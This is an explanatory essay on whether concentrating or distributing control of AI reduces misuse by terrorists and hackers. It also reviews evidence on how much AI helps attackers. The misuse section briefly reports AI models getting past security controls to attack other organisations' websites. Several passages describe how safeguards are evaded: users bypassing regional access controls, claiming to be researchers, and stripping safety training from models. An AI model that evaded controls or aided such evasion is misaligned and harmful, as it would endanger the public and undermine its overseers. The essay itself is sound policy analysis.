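# Centralised or distributed control of AI, and misuse by terrorists and hackers

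## What it means to centralise control of AI

Some researchers, companies and officials argue that powerful artificial intelligence (AI) is safer when only a few organisations control it, because terrorists and hackers find it harder to obtain. Others argue that centralised control makes such misuse worse, because a single theft or flaw can defeat all the protection it offers, and because defenders go without tools that attackers will get anyway.

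In this debate, centralised control means that a few bodies decide who may build, hold, change or use powerful AI, while distributed control means that many independent bodies or people make those decisions for themselves. A government or company can tightly control one of these activities without controlling the others, so an argument for centralising one may not apply to another.

### The decisions that someone can centralise

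A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training until the model performs well. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes weights as the billions of parameters that represent a model's knowledge, and the largest models now have trillions. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Centralising training means limiting who may produce weights in the first place, for instance by licensing developers or controlling the sale of the chips they need.

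A developer that has trained a model can keep the weights or give them away. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. According to the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published by Microsoft (2026), people can then inspect the model, modify it and run it on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so others can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. In an interview with CBS News, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared an open-weight model to a helper you take home, and a closed model to a helper you deal with under a company's control.

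Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* sets out a spectrum from closed models to open-source models, whose developers release the weights and also disclose their training code and information about their training data. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that open weights do not necessarily come with the code or data information, or with unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute the model. These legal limits matter little for misuse, since a licence is unlikely to stop someone who is already planning a crime. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that would set how open a model is according to an assessment of its risks.

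Much of the public debate is only about who may possess a model's weights. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights. Days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, disputed their claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Someone could take either side of this dispute without wanting a single developer or a single regulator.

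A company that keeps a model's weights to itself can still let many people use the model, or only a few. Anthropic sells access to most of its Claude models but offers one, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations for defensive security work, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. A rule that China's Commerce Ministry drafted in October 2026 distinguishes more clearly between possessing a model and using it. The draft would restrict companies from transferring the weights of the most capable Chinese models abroad, but they could still serve foreign customers through apps, websites and online services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministry cited the risk that non-state actors would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. Under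 the draft, a foreign hacker might be unable to obtain such a model's weights but still be able to open an account to use it.

Centralisation can also refer to who writes the rules for AI. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use the word only in this sense, to mean the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. They treat it as a spectrum. World trade is near the centralised end, with most of its rules under the World Trade Organization, and environmental policy is much nearer the other end, with hundreds of agreements that sometimes overlap. A single global institution could still allow many companies to train models, or only a few.

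Last, somebody has to decide whether to allow each particular use. A developer can decide centrally, for every user in the world, by training its model to refuse certain requests. The decision can also be made much further downstream, by an email provider that filters out fraudulent messages or a supplier that checks who is ordering dangerous biological material. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model cannot know whether the email is for marketing or for phishing (tricking someone into revealing a password). It could judge better with more information, such as the user's web search history, so a developer that wants to make these decisions centrally has a reason to gather more information centrally too.

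### From governments down to end users

Narayanan and Kapoor rank the places where someone can control an AI system, from the most centralised to the least: governments, model developers, application developers, deployers and end users. For a chatbot that helps a hospital sort its patients, a government may license the underlying model, a laboratory trains it, a software firm builds the chatbot on top of it, the hospital deploys the chatbot, and a nurse types in the questions. Any of the five could prevent a harmful use.

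Narayanan and Kapoor associate two general outlooks with this ranking. Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, is policy that limits how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability. Their examples include export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models. Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to prevent, absorb and recover from harm once a capability is widely available. People with the nonproliferation outlook place control as high in the ranking as they can, and people with the resilience outlook usually place it as low as they can. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to reject nonproliferation, but a supporter of strict licensing could accept the ranking and prefer the top of it.

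The ranking measures how high up a decision is made, but not how many bodies share that level. That number also matters, because an industry with one model developer is more centralised than an industry with twenty.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask what would change if one project in the West, instead of several, developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual work a person can. They use "centralisation" to mean only having one project instead of several. This narrow definition excludes a rule that nobody may train a significantly more capable model without the approval of a central body, which they list among the ways to govern several projects well. It does include an arrangement they describe in which a single project would do only the initial training and the safety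 tests, and would then have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

Having one regulator over many developers carries different misuse risks from having only one developer. If ten companies train powerful models under one licensing authority, there are ten sets of weights to guard and ten services to watch. The authority need not hold any weights, so a break-in at its offices might not expose a model, but an error in its rules would affect all ten companies. If the ten merged into one, there would be one set of weights and one service, but no rival with the skill and motive to expose what the project does wrong. Davidson and Hadshar count this loss as a disadvantage of a single project. A country could also have one developer and several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor favour what they call polycentric regulation, with a variety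 of regulators and ideally some competition among them.

### Misuse, and three routes to it

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. It differs from accidents and from misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user. In the summer of 2026, for example, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models of theirs had got past security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. Those incidents rightly alarmed governments, but they were not misuse, because no malicious user had directed the models to attack.

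A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a government's authority, here mainly terrorists, criminals and hackers. Hackers who work for a government are excluded, although they can do the same damage and investigators cannot always tell them from independent hackers.

Such a person can come by a powerful model in three ways.

Downloading and running open weights takes only an internet connection and enough computing power. The user needs no account with the developer, and the developer cannot see how the model is used or recall the file. Ding and Anderson write that hackers like open-weight systems because they can run them locally and configure them. They cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries. They do not specify whether the hackers ran downloaded copies or used DeepSeek's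 own online service, but both options were available because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

When an attacker uses a closed AI service, the company that runs it can watch what they do. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it banned and reported the accounts. Keeping the model closed did not keep these users out, but Anthropic could see them, which would have been much harder if they had been running the model on their own hardware.

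Someone who steals a model's weights has what a download would have given them, though the developer never meant to release the weights. Someone who steals access, for example by using an approved customer's password, can use only the service, but they get the customer's permissions, which may cover a model that the public cannot use. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin wrote in December 2026 that it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was taking weights from American AI companies. This is a judgement about plausibility rather than a report of a documented theft, and because it concerns a state with large resources, it does not show that a terrorist group could do the same.

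The decisions described above affect these routes differently. A ban on releasing open weights closes the download route for future models but does not affect copies people already have. Stricter checks on customers make the service route harder to misuse. Theft remains possible under both measures, and its likelihood depends on how well the holders protect their models.

Once the route is known, researchers use a few further terms to assess how much harm to expect. For a hacker breaking into computer networks, uplift is how much more he can do with an AI model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds beyond that of tools already available. If an older open-weight model already helps him nearly as much, a new model may give him great uplift but add little marginal risk. The offence-defence balance is whether the capability helps attackers or defenders more when both have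 the model. A single point of failure is a component that all the defenders depend on and whose breach or breakdown would defeat the whole defence.

### Four arrangements

Put together, these choices could yield a great many systems of control. Four of them cover most of what people propose or fear.

| Arrangement | Who trains the most capable models | Who holds the weights | Routes open to misuse |
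|---|---|---|---|
| One state project | One project, under one government or several | The project | Theft; the service, if the project offers one |
| A few closed companies | Those companies | Each company holds its own | The service; theft |
| Closed companies, with open-weight models some months behind | A few companies, with other developers following | The companies hold the newest; anyone can hold the followers' models | The service and theft for the newest models; download for the rest |
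| Openly released frontier models | Any developer with the means | Anyone | Download, which makes theft unnecessary |

"Frontier" models are the most capable models at a given time. The state project could belong to several countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines the idea that governments should develop AGI together.

The situation in late 2026 is closest to one in which closed companies lead and open-weight models follow some months behind. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* describes closed American models and open-weight Chinese ones, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls the Chinese developers "fast followers to the frontier". One of them, Moonshot AI, acknowledges that its most powerful open-weight model, Kimi K3, trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It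 also says that Kimi K3 beat some advanced closed models at rebuilding software projects from scratch, so the gap evidently varies by task. The national division is not complete, since OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also offer open-weight models.

A single state project looks unlikely by comparison, at least in the United States. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord based on self-regulation. The Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported in December that the companies had promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and wanted an independent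 committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge their compliance. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force under his intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, but its task is to coordinate federal efforts, not to train a model.

In China, there are signs that control of AI is moving towards a few closed companies. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, released its latest flagship model without the weights. The Commerce Ministry's draft rule would cover models that are trained on important Chinese data and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before transferring them. But the draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports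 that involve open-source AI. Depending on how officials apply those two provisions, the final rule could end the open release of China's best models or leave it largely unchanged.

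## The argument that fewer controllers mean less misuse

Many Western supporters of centralised control start from the same worry about non-state actors as China's draft export rule, but the worry alone does not justify restriction. For fewer controllers to mean less misuse, five things have to be true:

1. AI gives non-state actors large uplift, so that people who would otherwise fail at a serious attack could succeed.
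2. Attack outruns defence: when both sides have the same AI, attackers gain more from it or gain it sooner.
3. Someone can restrict access at a chokepoint, a place that everyone who wants the capability has to pass through, such as the sale of chips or the storage of weights.
4. Those who keep access are more careful with it, and guard it better, than those who lose it.
5. The restriction lasts long enough to matter, either because attackers never catch up or because defenders use the delay to prepare.

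The argument needs each of its premises. If AI gives terrorists little uplift, restricting it prevents little misuse. If defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, restriction makes everyone less safe. If there is no chokepoint where a restriction can be enforced, only law-abiding users will obey it. If the controllers are careless, they will lose the technology to the people they meant to exclude. And if a restriction holds for six months but nobody uses that time to prepare, it only delays the attack.

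### A world where destruction is easy

The best-known argument about attack outrunning defence concerns technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck, because it has not been particularly careful.

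Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but some of the expelled students would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and pay informants after the first cities were destroyed. In the pessimistic version,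 societies break into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

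An attack that does more harm can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen in that time that kills billions from a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to threaten civilisation, and he expects some group would succeed within a few years. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

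Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to devastate civilisation might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would need one such attacker or several hundred. He therefore looks to two other remedies. The first is preventive policing thorough enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. In his most extreme example, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers review whatever looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. The second is global governance strong enough to force unwilling states to police their own territory. He acknowledges that such powers could protect despots, and that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology would be a single point of failure.

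Both remedies control what people do, whereas centralised control of AI limits who has the technology. Bostrom thinks restricting access works very well against some threats but is useless against others, because it fails once the ingredients are everywhere. Licensing physicists, for example, would not have helped against easy nukes. His hypothesis therefore supports centralised control of AI only if powerful AI is hard to obtain, like enriched uranium, rather than widely available, like glass. He does recommend centralised access for part of biology, with a small number of closely monitored firms making DNA to order and the public unable to buy synthesis machines. A closed AI service works in much the same way.

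Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

### Well-meaning people who release too much

An attacker may get the tools for an attack from someone who intended no harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines what happens when several people can each take a step that affects everyone. To apply this to AI, suppose several developers have trained equally capable models, and each will publish the weights only if it believes that publication would do more good than harm. Each makes its own estimate, with some error. The weights become public if even one developer is optimistic enough, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, even if the average is accurate. The more developers there are, the further the highest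 estimate tends to be above the true value.

Suppose publication would do harm, and let *p* be the chance that a single developer wrongly judges it beneficial. With *N* developers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The model assumes that no developer is selfish, reckless or biased towards action. In one of the paper's examples, the true value of an action is −1 and agents' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then acts mistakenly about 16% of the time. With four agents the chance of a mistaken action is about 50%, and by the same formula it would be 82% with ten.

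One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits became the country's most reviled pest.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse is worse when nobody can undo the action. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, but one who withholds them can still publish later. Developers therefore have a reason to wait even when publishing looks slightly better than withholding, although waiting loses whatever good the model would have done in the meantime.

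Developers can counter the unilateralist's curse without a central controller. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each agent becomes less willing to act alone, by just enough to offset the group's tendency to act too often. Agents can share their evidence and reasoning or, failing that, each can require a more favourable estimate before acting. In one version of the model, the right threshold for that estimate is 0 for a lone agent, 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, measured in standard deviations of the error. Developers who followed this rule could all keep their models. The argument for compulsion is that some developers would not follow it, perhaps because they profit from publication. Central approval can also produce the opposite error. If any one of ten bodies could veto a release, the most pessimistic of them would decide, and useful models would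 go unreleased.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on an online forum, defends people who act alone. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The post also quotes Bostrom and colleagues, who concede that universal conformity might not have had a net positive effect on history. Its author accepts the need for caution with weapons technology, but argues that altruists who act alone add little danger because people already understand the harms of such technology. This argument is doubtful for AI, since the dispute over open weights in July 2026 showed that well-informed developers disagree about the effects of publication.

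### Counting the holders

A similar calculation applies to theft and accidental leaks. Suppose that any organisation holding a powerful model's weights has a 2% chance of having them stolen or leaked in a given year. This figure is only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real one. With ten independent holders, the chance that all ten keep their weights safe for the year is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The chance of at least one theft or leak is therefore about 18%, compared with 2% for a single holder.

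Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same formula for technologies that could end civilisation. If *E* independent holders each have a yearly probability *P* of disaster, the chance of no disaster in *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). Because the exponent is *E* times *y*, ten holders run the same risk in one year as one holder runs in ten. If the yearly probability is 2% per holder, the median time to the first leak is about 34 years with one holder and a little over three years with ten.

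These results depend on the assumptions that the failures are independent and that the 2% is the same for everyone.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| One holder at 2% | 2% |
| Ten independent holders at 2% each | 18.3% |
| Ten holders at 2%, with half of each one's risk coming from a shared flaw | 10.5% |
| Ten holders at 2%, with all of the risk coming from a shared flaw | 2% |
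| Nine independent holders at 1% and one at 11% | 18.7% |

Failures are correlated when holders rely on the same software, chips or cloud provider. If every leak came through a single flaw that exposed all ten holders, a leak would be no more likely with ten holders than with one. The table's intermediate case assumes a 1% chance that a shared flaw exposes everyone, plus a separate 1% chance for each holder, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99^10. Correlation therefore weakens the case for having fewer holders. It also raises the chance of losing all ten models at once, to about 1% in this example, compared with roughly one in a hundred million billion for ten independent holders. Losing all ten matters less if the models are equally capable, because a criminal needs only one of them.

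When the holders differ, it matters which of them remain. In the last row of the table the average risk is still 2%, but one careless organisation accounts for most of the danger. If a regulator shut that organisation out, the total risk would fall to 8.6%. The risk would be 1% if one careful holder had sole control, and 11% if the careless one did. The premise that controllers are more careful than those they exclude therefore matters as much as the number of controllers.

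Sotos states that any spread of probabilities around the average makes survival less likely. That is true when some holders are riskier than others, but not when all holders share the same unknown risk. If the yearly chance of a leak is equally likely to be 0.5% for all ten holders or 3.5% for all ten, the chance of at least one leak within a decade is 68%, compared with 87% if the yearly chance is known to be 2%.

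The rate may also depend on the number of holders. Thieves who once had ten targets would all go after the only one left, although it could also afford better guards. Under these assumptions, a sole holder is worse than ten only if its yearly risk exceeds 18.3%, about nine times the original figure. If the number of holders instead began at one and doubled every year as competitors caught up, the median time to the first leak would fall from 34 years to less than five.

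These figures exclude people who misuse a model through its developer's service. A company with a hundred million customers counts as one holder here, and having fewer such companies reduces this kind of misuse only if the remaining ones screen their customers better.

### Keeping AI from terrorists without a monopoly

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a detailed nonproliferation programme in response to the worry about terrorists. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They want states to treat powerful AI as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and to keep it from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states.

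They would spread technologies that favour defenders widely. They would limit those that favour attackers if the harm could grow to a catastrophe, and they consider it debatable whether to limit those that favour attackers but do only local harm.

Hendrycks and his co-authors put AI that can help with bioweapons or attacks on critical infrastructure in the catastrophic group. A cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Power and water systems often run for years on software with known flaws, because operators cannot interrupt the service to install a fix or because the software's maker has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one of these flaws, so defenders have to deal with all of them. The co-authors accept that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. The same model could therefore favour the attacker at a waterworks and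 the defender at a browser company, and a developer who publishes the model's weights cannot limit its use to the second case.

The first of the programme's three parts concerns chips. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient of each advanced chip, buyers would report every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and switch themselves off in the wrong country. In support of these controls, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. But running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, so chip controls do more to stop a group from building a powerful model than from using one it has downloaded.

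The second part is protecting model weights. They aim to stop well-resourced terrorists, and employees who might leak a model for ideological reasons. They think stopping the most capable states is implausible, because the effort would take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They also think publishing the weights of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower, since terrorists are much more likely to use such weapons. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

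The third part covers misuse through a developer's own service. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests. They would also filter inputs and outputs, and verify customers so that a known virologist could get help that an anonymous account could not. Governments would test these safeguards. If someone used a model to cause major harm, the law would presume its developer partly responsible. Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer this liability rule to licensing because the best safeguards can change every year and most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

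They nevertheless reject the most centralised arrangement, a single government project that seeks a monopoly on advanced AI. Rivals could find its data centre by satellite, and they think rivals would sabotage it before accepting permanent inferiority. Their strategy leaves several states and companies with powerful models. By the arithmetic above, the risk of leaks is higher than under a monopoly, but they accept it because they consider a race for monopoly more dangerous.

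### What falling costs imply

Limiting who controls AI becomes harder as better chips and training methods reduce the cost of reaching any given level of capability. Suppose that a model able to plan a serious cyberattack costs $1 billion to train today, which only a few companies and governments could afford, and that the cost falls by two-thirds every year. After six years the same capability would cost about $1.4 million, which a successful criminal gang could afford. On this view, restrictions can delay the spread of offensive capabilities to everyone who wants them, but can't prevent it.

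Delay can still be valuable. Bostrom expects that some dangerous technologies will at first need specialised equipment and skill, and that several years may pass before an average person can use them. During that time, screening the staff of a few laboratories could noticeably reduce the risk while others put more lasting protections in place. He also recommends speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the destructive ones. Delay helps little if defenders do nothing with it, but six years would help greatly if water companies spent them replacing vulnerable software.

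Falling costs can also lead supporters of control towards harsher measures. If protection never arrives, they can preserve the restriction only by extending it from the largest training runs to ordinary data centres and eventually to home computers. Once the means are everywhere, only people's behaviour is left to control, which is how Bostrom arrives at the idea of everyone wearing a camera around their neck. Supporters of resilience argue instead that if the capability will spread anyway, it is better to spend money on defences from the start.

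### Objections to the reasoning

Critics say that a catastrophe can be possible without being probable. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to scenarios like "easy nukes", and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Sotos's model gives very different results depending on how likely each capable person is to cause a catastrophe, which nobody knows. To estimate how many people might be able to use some future genetic technique to end civilisation, he counted the people who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. If each had a one in ten million chance per year of doing it, his formula would give civilisation a median survival time of 39 years. If the chance were one in a billion, it would give nearly 4,000 years.

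Supporters of central control can answer that their case does not depend on misuse being likely, because even a 1% chance of millions of deaths justifies expensive precautions. That is true, but central control also carries a small chance of disaster, since whoever holds it might abuse it. The mere possibility of disaster counts equally against both arrangements, so each side has to estimate how likely its feared outcome is.

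A terrorist also needs more than a model to carry out an attack. Sotos counts a person as holding civilisation-ending power only if that person can make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. He counts only about two such people for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although the designs are comparatively well known. A terrorist with stolen weights may still lack the materials, the laboratory skill or a way to spread a pathogen. If those obstacles hold, ten leaks might produce no attack.

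The argument from the number of holders also implies that nobody should hold powerful AI. Going from ten independent holders to five cuts the yearly risk of a leak from 18.3% to 9.6%, going from five to one cuts it to 2%, and having none would cut it to zero. People who favour a few controllers do not usually want none, so they must think that powerful AI does enough good in some hands to justify the risk. They then need to explain how much good is lost with each holder they exclude, including the defensive work that holder would have done.

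Someone can also find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be 33%. This is not an estimate of whether centralisation would work, because premises can be partly true and tend to be true or false together. For example, a chokepoint that some attackers can get past may still stop less capable ones.

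Four of the premises are almost entirely empirical. Experiments and records of attacks can show how much uplift AI gives and whether attackers or defenders benefit more. The record of earlier controls and the speed at which followers copy leading models can show whether a chokepoint exists and how long it lasts. The premise that controllers are more careful than the people they exclude is partly empirical, since it depends on facts such as how often companies lose their model weights, but it also depends on values. A government might protect a model from thieves while using it to hunt its critics, and whether that government counts as careful depends on whose safety is being considered.

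## How much AI has helped terrorists and hackers so far

The case for keeping powerful AI in few hands starts from the premise that it makes terrorists and hackers much more capable. Testing that premise means measuring marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond existing sources such as libraries and search engines. Showing that a model can provide dangerous information is not enough, because those sources provide it too.

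To estimate how much a model helps attackers, an analyst first specifies an attacker and a goal, since a model that helps a beginner write a fraudulent email may be useless to a professional hacker. She then compares how often such people succeed with existing tools and with the model added. Next she allows for the defences they would still have to beat, such as a spam filter, which can stop a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it. Finally, she calculates the expected harm with and without the model, by multiplying the number of people likely to try by their chance of success and the harm each success would do, and compares the two totals.

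Suppose 200 people a year attempt some kind of attack and 5% succeed, which makes ten successful attacks. If an AI model raises the success rate to 7%, there are four more. If it also encourages another 100 people to try, there are 21, eleven more than without the model. A study that measured only the success rate would miss seven of those eleven.

The result also depends on what the analyst counts as an existing tool. She compares AI with the internet alone to find out whether AI in general has helped attackers. She has to compare a new model with the internet and every model people can already download to decide whether another developer should publish its weights. Most of the evidence so far concerns the first comparison.

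### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made that comparison in a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous requests.

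For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without it. That difference was just short of statistically significant overall, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

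Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success anywhere from a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. They estimated a probability of about 85% that AI helped at all. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it deserves less weight than the main result.

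AI helped people get further before they failed. Its users were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial was too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to set up a laboratory or buy supplies, which a terrorist would have to do without attracting attention. The trial tested only novices. A trained biologist can recognise a model's wrong answers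 and ask better questions, so AI may help trained biologists more than it helped these students.

The trial's most serious limitation is that participants used models that are now old, the best of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's tests had put that model well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, according to the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic does not say the same of its current models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that the company has put stricter limits on them because they can handle far more complex scientific work. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI was not enabling beginners to make viruses in the summer of 2025, but weak evidence about what it could do for anyone a year later.

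### Scientists whose purpose is unclear

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse of Claude. The users were working scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, and Anthropic said it could not assert that they intended harm. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that they had bypassed regional access controls and disguised the purpose of their research.

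One of them wanted help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, to make it spread more easily and better evade the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The Indian Express adds that the company found signs that the work was meant for a military research body.

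If those signs were right, this was a state's programme and not a terrorist's. None of the five cases had a control group, so nobody can say how much Claude added to what a trained scientist with a laboratory could already do. Anthropic claims only that the cases are evidence of what its models can do. The cases are a reason to worry about experts, whom the trial left out, but not evidence that any non-state group has come closer to a biological weapon.

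### What models will tell a would-be terrorist

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to plan attacks, so the main test of AI's usefulness to terrorists examines only the models' answers. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports this pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley directs. His team put harmful requests to 27 models, four closed and 23 open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the team had listed. Each request came in three versions, in which the user admitted wanting to cause harm, gave no reason, or claimed to be a researcher.

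About a third of the answers gave a would-be attacker real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The team judged this by using software to run equivalent web searches, collecting what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and grading the models' answers against the results. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public information, and nine gave instructions accurate enough to act on.

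The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned the user that the request was dangerous but still answered it. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user admitted a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, although the technical content was the same. They refused about 80% of questions about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those on subjects such as avoiding detection.

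Third parties had deliberately removed the safety training from two of the 27 models, both open-weight, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. These two do not explain the overall result. Even if every answer from them counted as help, about 28% of the answers from the other 25 models also helped the attacker, assuming every model gave the same number of answers. Among models with their safeguards intact, openness made little difference. The two safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

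Hadley calls all his figures lower bounds, because his team asked each question once and never rephrased it or persisted after a refusal. They are fair lower bounds on how willing the models are to help, but they don't show that a third of would-be terrorists who consult a model become more dangerous. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on biology tests, yet the models made little difference to who completed the core sequence. A bomb-maker also has to turn correct instructions into something that works.

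### What terrorists have done with AI

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a record of real plots. By July 2026 it included more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI had served as an operational assistant, and these were linked to more than 70 deaths. The number of deaths doesn't measure uplift, because some of the attackers would have killed the same people with the help of a search engine, and in most cases nobody can know whether a given attacker would have.

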